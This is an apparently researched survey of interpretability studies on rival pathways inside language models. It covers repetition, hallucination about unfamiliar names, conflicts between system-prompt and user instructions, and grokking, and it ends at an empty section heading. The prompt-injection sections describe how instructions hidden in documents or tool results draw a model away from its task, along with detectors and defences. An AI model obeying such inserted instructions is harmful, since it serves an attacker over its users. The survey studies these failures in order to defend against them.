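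Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, a paper since withdrawn, proposed that induction heads crowd out all other heads. They asked models to repeat a token between 2 and 512 times, and the models usually went on too long. For each generated token, they calculated

τ = (total importance of the induction heads) / (total importance of all heads),

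where a head's importance is its effect in activation patching, ignoring the sign. They called the induction heads "toxic" when τ reached 0.65. In Qwen2.5 7B, τ rose sharply during long repetitions and stayed relatively low on ordinary benchmarks.

A high τ shows that these heads contribute most to copying, which is what the researchers selected them for. It doesn't show that the other heads contributed less than before, because a strong head can outweigh the others without suppressing them.

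The proposed repair weakens the induction heads as the output grows, dividing their outputs at step t by either log(t + 2) or t. According to the paper's table, when asked for 512 repetitions, the model produced about 119 with log(t + 2) and about 187 with t, which contradicts the paper's claim that it followed the requested count up to 512. Dividing by t leaves the heads with a hundredth of their strength at step 100, yet the repetition continued well past that point, so something else must have been sustaining it.

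The models overshoot far more often than they stop early, which the paper also takes as evidence that they can count. But a model that had lost count would overshoot too if it copied by default. If the induction heads had been overriding a working count, weakening them should have brought the total close to 512. Instead, the total depended on how quickly the researchers weakened the heads, which suggests that the model was copying because it had no count.

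## The default "I don't know" against recognition of a name

Chat models can often decline questions they can't answer, and in some, declining may be the default. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that favour declining and seem to be active for any question. Features for familiar names inhibit these features. If the model recognises a name but has learned little else about it, this inhibition can lead it to invent an answer.

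### How a familiar name leads to an answer

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare two questions, one about which sport Michael Jordan plays and one about Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't know. Claude answered "Basketball" to the first. To the second, it apologised and said that it could find no definite record of such a person. The graphs suggest the following steps:

1. Features that respond to the chat format activate a group of "can't answer" features.
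2. The words of a name activate "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. If the model has learned about the person, features specific to that person activate "known answer" and "known entity" features.
4. These inhibit the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, which leaves the model free to answer.

With Batkin, the last two steps don't happen. Another group of features still promotes naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh it. The default depends on the chat format. Without that format, when the prompt was just "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the same model continued with "Pickleball".

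Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features directly. Strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made Claude name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Inhibiting them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words of doubt, such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Claude decline the Jordan question, and most of the effects required changes much larger than the features' normal activations. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

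### A researcher's papers

When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, Claude said it couldn't confidently name one.

None of the "known answer" features were active for Batson. Several were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and inhibited the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited these "known answer" features strongly enough, Claude declined to name a paper by Karpathy. The model had apparently used familiarity with the name as a sign that it had the answer.

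Other models also represent familiarity separately from knowledge. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found that familiarity with a name diverged from factual reliability in Bielik, a family of Polish language models, and in two Gemma 4 models. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark that includes questions about things that don't exist, suggests that models can detect their lack of knowledge about rarely mentioned places and have enough knowledge of frequently mentioned ones to identify an invented place. Models would then be most likely to invent answers about moderately familiar places.

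### Declining for lack of knowledge and declining for safety

Claude also starts with an apology when it refuses a harmful request, so readers can't tell from the first words of a response why it declined. The mechanism seems to be different, however. Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular dangers that activate more general "harmful request" features, which then lead to a refusal. Claude needs to detect harm to refuse such a request, whereas it declines a question about an unfamiliar name because it hasn't recognised the name.

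### Finding the features in open models

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used the names of about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, such as a film's director and release date, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the names in between, which are most like Karpathy's.

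The researchers found the features using *sparse autoencoders*, networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few directions from a list of thousands. Because so few are active at a time, each direction often corresponds to something recognisable, and researchers can treat it as a feature.

For each feature, they calculated

s = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it).

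The score for unknown-name features is the same difference with the sign reversed. Each feature has separate scores for players, films, cities and songs and is ranked by the lowest of them, so a feature that worked only for films would rank low. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top known-name feature responded to "12 Angry Men" and the top unknown-name feature to "20 Angry Men", a film that doesn't exist.

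Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B by adding the unknown-name direction to its activations. The model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names and could also decline questions about a famous player. Adding the known-name direction made it invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown, but lowered the overall refusal rate only slightly. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-name direction didn't lower refusals. By contrast, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering can suppress refusals as easily as it can induce them.

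The autoencoders for Gemma were trained on the base model, yet their features also affected the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training used a recognition mechanism the base model already had. This fits the Batkin example, in which the same model guesses in one format and declines to answer in the other.

They also found a way that recognizing a name may affect recall of facts about it. In Gemma 2 2B, the attention heads that retrieve facts about a name attended to it more when the name was known. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced this attention, even for known names. So besides encouraging the model to decline, the direction may also weaken the pathway that would supply a right answer.

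### Does the model use these features?

Ferrando and colleagues steered the model very strongly, adding a vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector. The response did not change smoothly with steering strength. When asked where a player called Leo Barnhorst was born, Gemma answered "Berlin, Germany" without steering and declined to answer at a strength of 200. At 500, it wrote that Barnhorst was a professional soccer player.

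Che and Li (2026, *Does the Model Use the Feature?*) repeated the steering on Gemma 2 2B and raised the refusal rate on unknown names from 33% to 79%. They then set the unknown-name feature to a high value that it reaches on ordinary prompts, changing it only at the last token of the name. The refusal rate rose by 1.5 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect. Pushing the feature far above its natural range at the same token raised the rate by 12 points.

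Another test used 148 matched pairs of questions, one about a known name and one about an unknown name. Gemma declined to answer the questions about unknown names 27.7 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-name feature's value into the question about the known name reproduced only 12% of this gap, and copying in the other direction removed 7%. The corresponding figures for the known-name feature were 5% and 20%. With so few pairs, none of these four copying effects was clearly different from zero.

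A single feature may capture only part of what the model uses to recognise a name. Che and Li also tested a direction calculated as the difference between the average activations for known and unknown names.

| Model | Gap reproduced by copying the direction's value in | Gap removed by copying it out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |

In Llama, the signal is almost enough to make the model decline, but removing it at one token changes little, perhaps because other components carry the same information. Ferrando and colleagues had earlier prevented every component of Gemma 2 2B from writing in the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. The evidence that a recognition signal affects refusals is therefore stronger than the evidence that a single feature carries it.

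Detecting an unfamiliar name also doesn't guarantee control over the response. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) perfectly separated real names from invented ones such as "Norlandia" using layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B. Yet adding the direction that separated them led to more invented answers, and amplifying a feature that responded to 88% of the invented names and none of the real ones did not change refusals. They also found that a detection direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction that promotes refusal words. The failed interventions are stronger evidence against the proposed mechanism than this angle, which is weak evidence because later layers could still convert a recognition signal into a refusal.

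*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (Vicentino) reports a similar feature in the larger Qwen3.6-27B, but steering with it didn't make the model better at declining when it should. Removing 200 features at once raised the share of wrong answers about known names from 62% to 77% and lowered the share of correct answers from 8% to zero. Because so few answers were correct even before the removal, the test gives little evidence about names the model knows well.

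### Models with a different default

Declining is not the default in every chat model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B. It declined 147 of them, all about events after its training data ended. It never declined the obscure questions about earlier events, although it got two-thirds of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong winner of the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. Kazei concludes that this model attempts an answer by default and declines when something in the question, such as a recent year, prompts it to.

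Llama 3.2 3B looks more like Claude, since it declined 97.5% of the recent questions it failed to answer correctly. But this evidence is only behavioural, and the recent year in a question could also have triggered the refusal. Kazei attributes the difference between the models to their later training. Llama 3's developers generated refusals for questions the model had answered confidently but wrongly, and used them as training examples.

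In Qwen, a sparse autoencoder revealed features that predict a refusal but none that predict an invented answer. That would make sense if an invented answer is just what the model produces when it tries to answer without knowing the fact. But the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the activations, so it could have missed a feature that predicts invention. *Where Confabulation Lives*, by Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, does report directions associated with inventing facts about unknown names.

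Kazei also tested whether refusals hide correct answers. Pushing Qwen's activations away from refusal turned 23 of 30 refusals into wrong answers, while 28 of 30 previously correct answers stayed correct. Most of the refusals were therefore apparently not suppressing a right answer.

### A gate or a rival

In the mechanism proposed for Claude, recognising Karpathy's name weakens the pathway for declining to answer, which lets a guess through. Recognition acts as a gate because it doesn't support any particular paper, whereas a rival mechanism would promote the wrong paper itself.

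Suppose the push to decline starts at 3.0 and recognition subtracts from it. The numbers are invented.

| Question | Recognition | Push to decline | Push to the best available answer | Output | Output without recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's sport | 3.0 | 0 | 4.0 (basketball) | Right answer | Right answer |
| Batkin's sport | 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 (some sport) | Declines | Declines |
| Karpathy's paper | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 (a famous paper) | Invented answer | Declines |

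Declining and guessing compete here, and the outcome depends on whether the model recognizes the name. Its guess for Karpathy's paper is no stronger than its guess for Batkin's sport. The model guesses in Karpathy's case only because the push to decline has fallen from 3.0 to 0.8.

The Karpathy case meets only some of the tests for a lost competition. If the model doesn't know any of Karpathy's papers, it should decline to answer. Claude has a pathway for declining, but recognition of the name may have turned it off on the failing input, rather than leaving it active but outweighed. Recognition and declining also aren't separable, because weakening one strengthens the other. The features that suggest a famous paper could be a separable competitor, but Lindsey and colleagues intervened on recognition, not on those features.

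Weakening recognition corrects the error without adding any information about Karpathy's papers. But any strong enough push towards declining would also correct it, so a good repair must also leave the model answering questions it can answer. The words of doubt on the Jordan question suggest that this repair interferes with those answers. The recognition features found with Jordan's name also affected the Karpathy question, but two prompts are limited evidence that they would affect new inputs in the same way.

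Weakening the features that suggest a paper, while leaving recognition of the name alone, would help distinguish the two accounts. If the push to decline is still there but too weak, as in the table, the model should then decline. If recognition has switched that push off completely, the model should guess differently or answer incoherently.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe something closer to two competing mechanisms. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that were unanswerable because the answer was unknown or the supplied text lacked it. Just before the first word of each response, they compared the highest logit among words that begin a refusal with the highest among all other words. The difference favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. Support for answering built up over roughly the first 80%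 of the layers, whether or not the model eventually declined. Late components then pushed towards declining, but often too weakly to overcome that support.

Removing the supposed rival did not repair the errors, even though they look like the result of a lost competition. When Nguyen and colleagues ablated the components they had labelled as promoting an answer, the models changed from declining to answering far more often (31.7%) than the reverse (3.4%). These components seem to help the models tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so they can't simply be a pathway for guessing. Strengthening, by a factor of up to 3, the components that favour declining reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it also raised refusals of answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models mostly became more reluctant to answer, without becoming much better at judging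 when they should.

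## Conflicting instructions in one prompt

A deployed model often receives instructions from more than one source. The developer of an application writes a *system prompt* with general rules, the user types requests, and documents or tool results, such as emails and web pages, can contain more instructions. Suppose the system prompt requires answers only in French and the user asks for an answer only in English. Answering in English is an error if the system prompt has more authority. Since the model can write French, the likely explanations are that the user's instruction outweighed the system prompt's or that the model never represented the system prompt as ranking higher.

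### The order of authority

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI argued that language models treated every instruction as if it had the highest privilege. They compared a model to an operating system, which gives trusted code more privileges than other programs, and proposed making models follow the more privileged instruction when two conflict. The usual ranking puts the system prompt first, the user second and tool results last.

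OpenAI's published rules keep this principle. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has an authority level and that when two conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, which links to the December 2025 version of the rules, lists the levels as root, system, developer and user. The developer level corresponds to what most studies call a system prompt. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, says models should ignore instructions in untrusted data by default.

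*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that whether a text counts as data depends on the request. If the user asks for a summary of an email that says "Please reply in French", that sentence is data. If the user asks the model to do what the email says, the same sentence becomes an instruction with the user's authority.

Models have to work out these differences from a single sequence of tokens. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that this sequence contains the system prompt, the user's messages and the tool results, with special markers around each part. A word starts out as the same vector whoever wrote it. Some formats don't mark the system prompt separately. Gemma 3 27B's format, for example, puts it inside the user's turn, according to *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026).

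### How often models follow the order

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models with harmless conflicting demands about language, capital letters, word count, sentence count and keywords. They put one demand in the system prompt and an incompatible one in the user's message, then swapped them, because a model that always writes in lowercase would otherwise seem to be following the system prompt whenever it asked for lowercase. The table shows how often the models met a single demand, and how often they met only the higher-ranking demand in a conflict. For the last column, the researchers labelled the two demands in the prompt and told the model which one to put first.

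| Model | One demand | Conflict | Conflict, priority stated in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 75.1% |

The models could meet most of the demands, so few of the failures came from inability. They rarely told the user about the conflict. Llama 3.1 70B mentioned it most often, in 20.3% of replies.

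*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of tasks, including translation, password checks and tool use, in 3,538 examples. When a lower-ranking instruction conflicted with the main one, average scores fell from 91.9 to 70.0 for GPT-4o, from 87.6 to 47.8 for Qwen2 72B and from 92.3 to 14.0 for Llama 3.1 70B. Part of the drop may reflect the scoring, which penalises replies that ask for clarification or carry out both instructions.

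Newer models do much better. On *IH-Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 followed the higher-ranking instruction in 97.2% of conflicts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96.0% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 89.4%. Its tests differ too much from the earlier ones for an exact comparison, but the failure rates of 2024 models no longer describe the best systems.

A high score doesn't show why the model chose the right instruction. A system prompt comes first, has its own markers and usually reads like a policy, and any of these could influence the choice. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) varied these three features separately in 14 open models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. In one of its tasks, up to five sources each demand a different style for the same field names, such as camelCase or snake_case.

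Position had a large effect on which line the models followed. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the lines were in separate messages, this fell to between 23% and 63%. When an instruction at the start of the system message conflicted with a later line, every Qwen model usually followed the later line. The two gpt-oss models usually followed the earlier instruction when they acted at all.

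The system role sometimes made an instruction less effective. In tasks about choosing a tool or a file, Laddha and colleagues put the same instruction first, in either the system message or a user message, and labelled it as the operator's policy both times. Every model followed it over the conflicting instruction less often when it was in the system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points.

### Attention to an inserted instruction

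An instruction inside a document can also change where a model's attention goes. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly each attention head attended from the prompt's last token to the original instruction. When the data contained another instruction, this attention fell sharply in some heads and moved to the inserted text. They call this shift the *distraction effect*.

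To find these heads, they compared 30 random sentences with and without an inserted instruction. If μ is a head's average attention to the original instruction and σ its standard deviation, they kept the head if

μ(without) − 4σ(without) > μ(with) + 4σ(with).

Only about three of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3 8B (0.3%) passed. The selected heads' average attention to the original instruction then served as a detector. Across five models with up to 9 billion parameters, it scored 0.99 to 1.00 on one benchmark and 0.97 to 0.99 on another, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

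These scores show that the heads respond to inserted instructions, but not that the heads cause the model to follow them. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so attention to new text reduces attention to other text. Hung and colleagues found that the kinds of insertion that succeeded more often also drew more attention away, which is consistent with the heads playing a causal role. But they did not restore the attention and check whether the model returned to its original task.

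The effect also seems to depend on short, simple inputs. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) repeated the test on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents read long tool results. The detector's average score fell to 0.57, close to guessing. In Qwen2 1.5B, 41.7% of the heads attended relatively more to the user's instruction when the tool result contained another instruction, so a general shift of attention from the right instruction to the wrong one can't be the whole explanation. A classifier that weighted all the heads and was trained on AgentDojo examples scored 0.94, so attention still contains a signal, but the 51 examples are too few to show which heads carry it.

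### What models represent about the source

Ye and colleagues looked for a model's internal representation of who wrote each part of a prompt. They put identical web text inside the markers for different roles and trained probes to identify the role, so the probes could learn only what the markers changed. They then applied the probes to real user messages in four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. When they placed these messages inside the markers for tool results, the probes still gave "user" a probability of 76% to 88%, and never gave "tool" more than 20%. The models apparently inferred the role mostly from writing style.

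gpt-oss-20b identified system prompts by position rather than style. Early text registered as system text with or without the markers, while a genuine system prompt placed 100 tokens into the sequence had a "system" score of only about 5%. On 160 of the conflicts from Geng and colleagues, the ratio of the "system" score to the "user" score helped predict whether the model would follow the user's instruction, with a detection score of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length alone.

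Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has no internal boundary between roles, which goes further than their evidence. The probes could tell the roles apart on neutral text where only the markers differed, so the markers do affect the signal that the probes read. Style and position affect the same signal more strongly when they point to a different role. This resembles a competition over who is speaking rather than over what to answer.

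The distinction may also fade as the model processes the prompt. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B's activations for instruction text and user text. The difference peaked at layer 8 and shrank in later layers, and the two groups overlapped throughout. However, the distinction may no longer be necessary in later layers if earlier layers have already determined which instruction the model will follow.

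### Where the model settles the conflict

In the same Llama model, the decision seems to form early. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) trained probes to predict which of two conflicting instructions a reply would follow, and their accuracy levelled off at about layer 10 of 32. Balp-Straffon and colleagues predicted the outcome with 97% accuracy on a balanced sample. Predictions based only on the type of conflict and its wording were 80% accurate.

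Neither result shows that the model represents authority, because a model that always chose bulleted lists over numbered ones would also contain information about which instruction it would follow.

Zeng also split the score of the reply's first word into contributions from the two instructions, counting only what attention heads carried directly to the output. In 25.6% of the conflicts between system and user, one instruction raised the word's score and the other lowered it. The system instruction had the larger effect in 10.9% of these opposed cases. (The paper gives 10.9% as a share of all prompts, but that share is actually 6.5%.) This is direct evidence that the instructions had opposing effects in about a quarter of the prompts, usually with the user's stronger, though the first word often reveals little about a demand such as a word limit.

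Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tried to change the outcome by averaging the directions from four probes, one per conflict, and adding the result to layer 12. The share of replies that followed the system prompt rose from 13.2% to 53.0%, excluding incoherent text. In the conflicts between bulleted and numbered lists and between two opening greetings, this steering worked whichever demand was in the system prompt. The model must therefore have kept some record of which instruction was which, although that record could be of their order alone, since the system prompt always came first.

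For the other two conflicts, JSON against plain text and past against present tense, steering worked with the demands one way round and failed completely when they were swapped. This would happen if the vector pushed the output towards a particular format or tense, regardless of who asked for it.

### Marking data at the input

If models lose track of where text came from, one solution is to build the source into the text's representation. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, did this by rotating the starting vector of every data token by 90 degrees. They split the vector into pairs of numbers and turned each pair:

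(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁).

The rotation adds no parameters, keeps each vector's length, and leaves instruction tokens unchanged. The application decides which text is data, so text in a document cannot change its own label. Zverev and colleagues then fine-tuned six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and inputs. None of these examples taught the models to resist inserted instructions.

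The separation test places an unrelated instruction either among the instructions, where the model should follow it, or in the data, where it should not. The rotation raised the separation score by 12.3 points in Llama 2 7B and by 44.1 points in Mistral 7B, compared with models trained on the same examples with ordinary markers. General usefulness stayed about the same. On one benchmark of instructions hidden in text, models obeyed them 4.9% of the time on average, down from 14.7%. The gains were uneven, and on another benchmark Llama 2 7B obeyed slightly more often than it did without the rotation.

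Measurements inside Llama 3.1 8B support the intended explanation. A direction associated with instructions was active on 39% of the inserted tokens in the ordinary model and on 15% with the rotation. Zverev and colleagues also gave the inserted tokens the unrotated vectors that instructions normally have, keeping the words and their positions the same. The model then followed the inserted instruction almost twice as often, so the source signal itself has a causal effect in these models.

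An earlier design, instructional segment embedding, adds a learned vector to data tokens instead of rotating them. It made instructions and data perfectly separable at the first layer, but this advantage largely disappeared in later layers, and separation scores did not improve consistently. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) addresses this weakness by supplying the signal in the intermediate layers as well. However, it gives system and user instructions the same privilege, so it would not help a model choose between French and English in the opening example.

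### Outweighed or never represented

The two explanations can produce the same wrong answer. Suppose a model's general preference for English over French is worth c, coming first is worth p, and the system role is worth a. If the system prompt asks for French, the lead of French over English is

d = p + a − c.

With p = 0.3, a = 0.8 and c = 2.0, d is −0.9, and the model answers in English even though the system role favoured French. With a = 0, d is −1.7, and the model makes the same error, but the role has no effect. Tripling a would fix the first error (d = +0.7) and leave the second unchanged. Researchers can measure a by comparing the same two instructions, in the same order, with and without the system role.

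Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested 41 conflicts, comparing how often a model followed a demand in the system prompt with how often it followed the same demand when it came first of two in a single user message. Gemma 4 31B followed the demand 45 percentage points more often in the system prompt and gpt-oss-20b 20 points more often, but Llama 3.1 8B followed it 29 points less often. The Llama result may not come from the system role itself, because the system condition also splits the demands between two messages. Laddha and colleagues found that such a split alone greatly weakens the first instruction. When they used separate messages in both conditions, the system role still reduced compliance in the tool and file tasks.

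For the Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B, missing authority is therefore a better explanation than a correct but weak authority signal, since the system role often gives no advantage at all. These models can use a ranking when it is stated. Qwen 3.5 9B, with its written reasoning switched on, followed numbered priorities in the prompt 91% of the time, yet an instruction placed first in the system message won only 12% of its conflicts. The large gains that Geng and colleagues achieved by stating the priority in words also support this explanation. The user's instruction may still outweigh the system prompt's inside the model, as Zeng's opposed contributions suggest, but without the contribution from authority that should have settled the conflict.

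Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-20b give weight to the system role in the 41 conflicts, so in some of their remaining errors, the model may have represented the right instruction as more important but still not followed it. Showing this would require weakening the influence of the user's instruction inside the model on a prompt that it gets wrong. Deleting the user's instruction from the prompt does make the models follow the remaining one, since all eight models that Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested followed an instruction given alone at least 94% of the time. But deletion changes the task, so it doesn't test a pathway inside the model.

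The evidence that models misrepresent the source of an instruction is stronger for instructions inside documents. Ye and colleagues found that models represent such text as if a user had written it. In the vector swap by Zverev and colleagues, changing only the source signal changed the models' obedience.

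## Why training leaves rival pathways in one model

The rival pathways in the previous cases, such as recalling a fact and copying from the prompt, all develop during training. Models learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to reduce the prediction error on the training data. Any mechanism that reduces this error can grow this way. If two mechanisms give the same answers on the training data, reducing the prediction error alone doesn't require removing either, even if they would disagree on new inputs.

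### Memorising first and generalising later

Small networks sometimes reach perfect accuracy on their training examples while doing badly on new ones, then become accurate on new ones after much more training. This delayed improvement is called *grokking*. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to two circuits (pathways from input to logits). One memorises the training examples, and the other computes the answer by a general method.

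Their explanation depends on *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters. Larger logits give correct answers a higher probability, which reduces the prediction error, but they usually require larger parameters. A circuit is more *efficient* if it produces the same logit with smaller parameters. Grokking occurs when the general circuit is more efficient but develops more slowly. In a simulation, the network never generalised if the general circuit was less efficient, and generalised without delay if both circuits developed equally fast.

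The less efficient circuit can remain after training. Suppose the two circuits together have to add 6 to the right answer's logit. Adding g through the general circuit incurs a penalty of g², and adding m through the memorising circuit incurs 4m². Using only the general circuit gives a penalty of 36, but the best split, g = 4.8 and m = 1.2, gives 28.8. This example assumes that doubling a circuit's output requires doubling its parameters. In deeper circuits, where small increases in every layer multiply together, keeping only one circuit can give the lowest penalty. Varma and colleagues show that both outcomes are possible in their model.

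A memorising circuit has to store every new example, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while the general circuit's efficiency stays the same. At some *critical dataset size* the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers that added two numbers and gave the remainder after division by 113. They predicted that a network that had already generalised would return to memorising if trained further on a small enough part of the same data. It did, and its accuracy on unseen sums fell from 100% to nearly zero. The change was abrupt and, as predicted, didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay.

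Near the critical size, researchers looked for networks that kept both circuits at similar strength. At least 6 of 200 runs ended with middling accuracy on new sums, which is what such a mixture would produce. But grokking can also occur without weight decay, so the explanation is incomplete.

*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) examined individual neurons in a network that received 40 inputs, each 1 or −1, and had to output the product of three of them without being told which three. After grokking, 6 or 8 of its 1,000 neurons were enough to reproduce its predictions. These neurons had grown rapidly just before the transition, while most of the others shrank towards zero, so one side of the competition nearly vanished. In a separate addition task, the early network did more than memorise, since it could solve unseen sums that swapped the two numbers in a sum it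 had seen.

### Learning from the prompt or from the weights

A similar contest occurs between using the prompt and recalling the training data. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from 4 to 2,048 Markov chains, which are random processes where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. The model could identify which training chain produced a sequence and recall that chain's probabilities (*retrieval*), or estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself (*inference*). Either method could count single states or pairs of neighbouring states, which gives four algorithms.

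Park and colleagues varied the number of chains, the amount of training, the context length and the model size. A weighted average of the four algorithms matched the model's predictions almost perfectly. Retrieval dominated when there were few chains, and inference when there were many. With an intermediate number, inference based on pairs dominated for a while before retrieval slowly replaced it. As that happened, predictions for the training chains kept improving, but predictions for new chains got worse.

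Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the circuits behind these algorithms and found evidence of a race. Suppose two circuits give the correct next state probabilities a and b, and the model gives the first circuit a weight of θ. Its overall probability for that state is

θa + (1 − θ)b.

Training raises θ when a is larger than b. Each circuit's training signal is multiplied by its weight, so at θ = 0.8 the leading circuit's multiplier is four times the other's. An early lead can therefore determine which circuit wins, even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

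The model normally needed about 94 chains before inference from pairs won out over memorisation. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the inference circuit alone, this threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by giving the model the identity of each chain, the threshold rose tenfold. Near 94 chains, the random starting point determined which circuit won. These interventions are stronger evidence of competition than the weighted average, which describes only the model's output.

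Rival strategies can also help each other develop. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) gave a two-layer model two labelled handwritten characters and had it label a third from the same class as one of them. Each class kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either copy the label from the matching example or recall the label it had learned for that class.

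Researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt to test whether the model was copying a label or remembering one. At first the model gave the swapped label, which indicated copying, but after more training it gave the remembered one. Even then, it could use its memory only if the remembered label appeared somewhere in the prompt. Both strategies used almost the same second layer, while the attention heads in the first layer switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. When copying was the only strategy that worked, it developed slowly, but it developed quickly when the researchers supplied the second layer of a model that had learned to remember labels.

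Because of this sharing, the two strategies aren't fully separable. When researchers test the model also matters. For part of training, the model had both strategies, so a wrong answer could mean that the strategy that would have answered correctly lost to the other. Later, the model could no longer use new labels given only in the prompt, so the same wrong answer would reflect a missing capability.

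### Predicting the winner from fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predict which strategy will dominate without looking inside the model. They trained transformers to estimate the mix of balls in an urn, fit straight-line relationships and classify items, while varying the number of training tasks and the amount of training. They compared a *memorising predictor*, which assumes that every new sequence comes from a training task, with a *generalising predictor*, which allows for any task of the same kind. The memorising predictor's weight is 1 / (1 + e^(−η)), where

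η = γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK.

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much better the memorising predictor fits the training data, and ΔK is the penalty for its extra complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity from how far they could compress each predictor's code and data. They fitted only three constants: γ, α and the weight given to complexity.

Early in training, the complexity penalty favours the simpler generalising predictor. The memorising predictor's advantage in fit accumulates with training and can eventually outweigh the penalty. If α were 0.5, doubling the penalty would quadruple the training needed for memorisation to take over. The formula closely matched the transformers' behaviour, with an R² of 0.97 on the straight-line task. Larger models memorised more, which the formula represents as a smaller complexity penalty.

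Fit and complexity are probably not the whole explanation. In the experiment by Gibson and colleagues, slowing one circuit's learning changed which circuit won, although it affects neither fit nor complexity. The formula also covers only two strategies, and Wurgaft and colleagues tested it on the kinds of sequence used in training.

### What this predicts about errors

Training minimises average error, so common inputs affect a pathway's strength more than rare ones do. In an invented example, a procedure adds 1.0 to the right answer's lead on every input, while a heuristic adds h on common inputs and subtracts h on rare ones. The table gives the value of h that minimises average prediction error.

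| Share of rare inputs | Best heuristic strength h | Lead on common inputs | Lead on rare inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.65 | +4.65 | −2.65 |
| 5% | 2.17 | +3.17 | −1.17 |
| 20% | 0.97 | +1.97 | +0.03 |

The procedure is equally strong in every row, but it wins on rare inputs only when they make up about a fifth of the data. A change in the training data can therefore correct or introduce an error without giving the model a new ability. The example holds the procedure's strength fixed, but if training could keep strengthening it, the procedure would eventually win on rare inputs too, because it always gives the right answer.

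The worsening predictions for new Markov chains are the closest experimental support, but they only compare familiar chains with chains the model has never seen, so they don't show how rare an input must be before the wrong pathway wins. The grokking experiment is better evidence that data can change which pathway wins, because the model returned to memorising after Varma and colleagues changed the data only by removing examples.

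### How far the results carry over to language models

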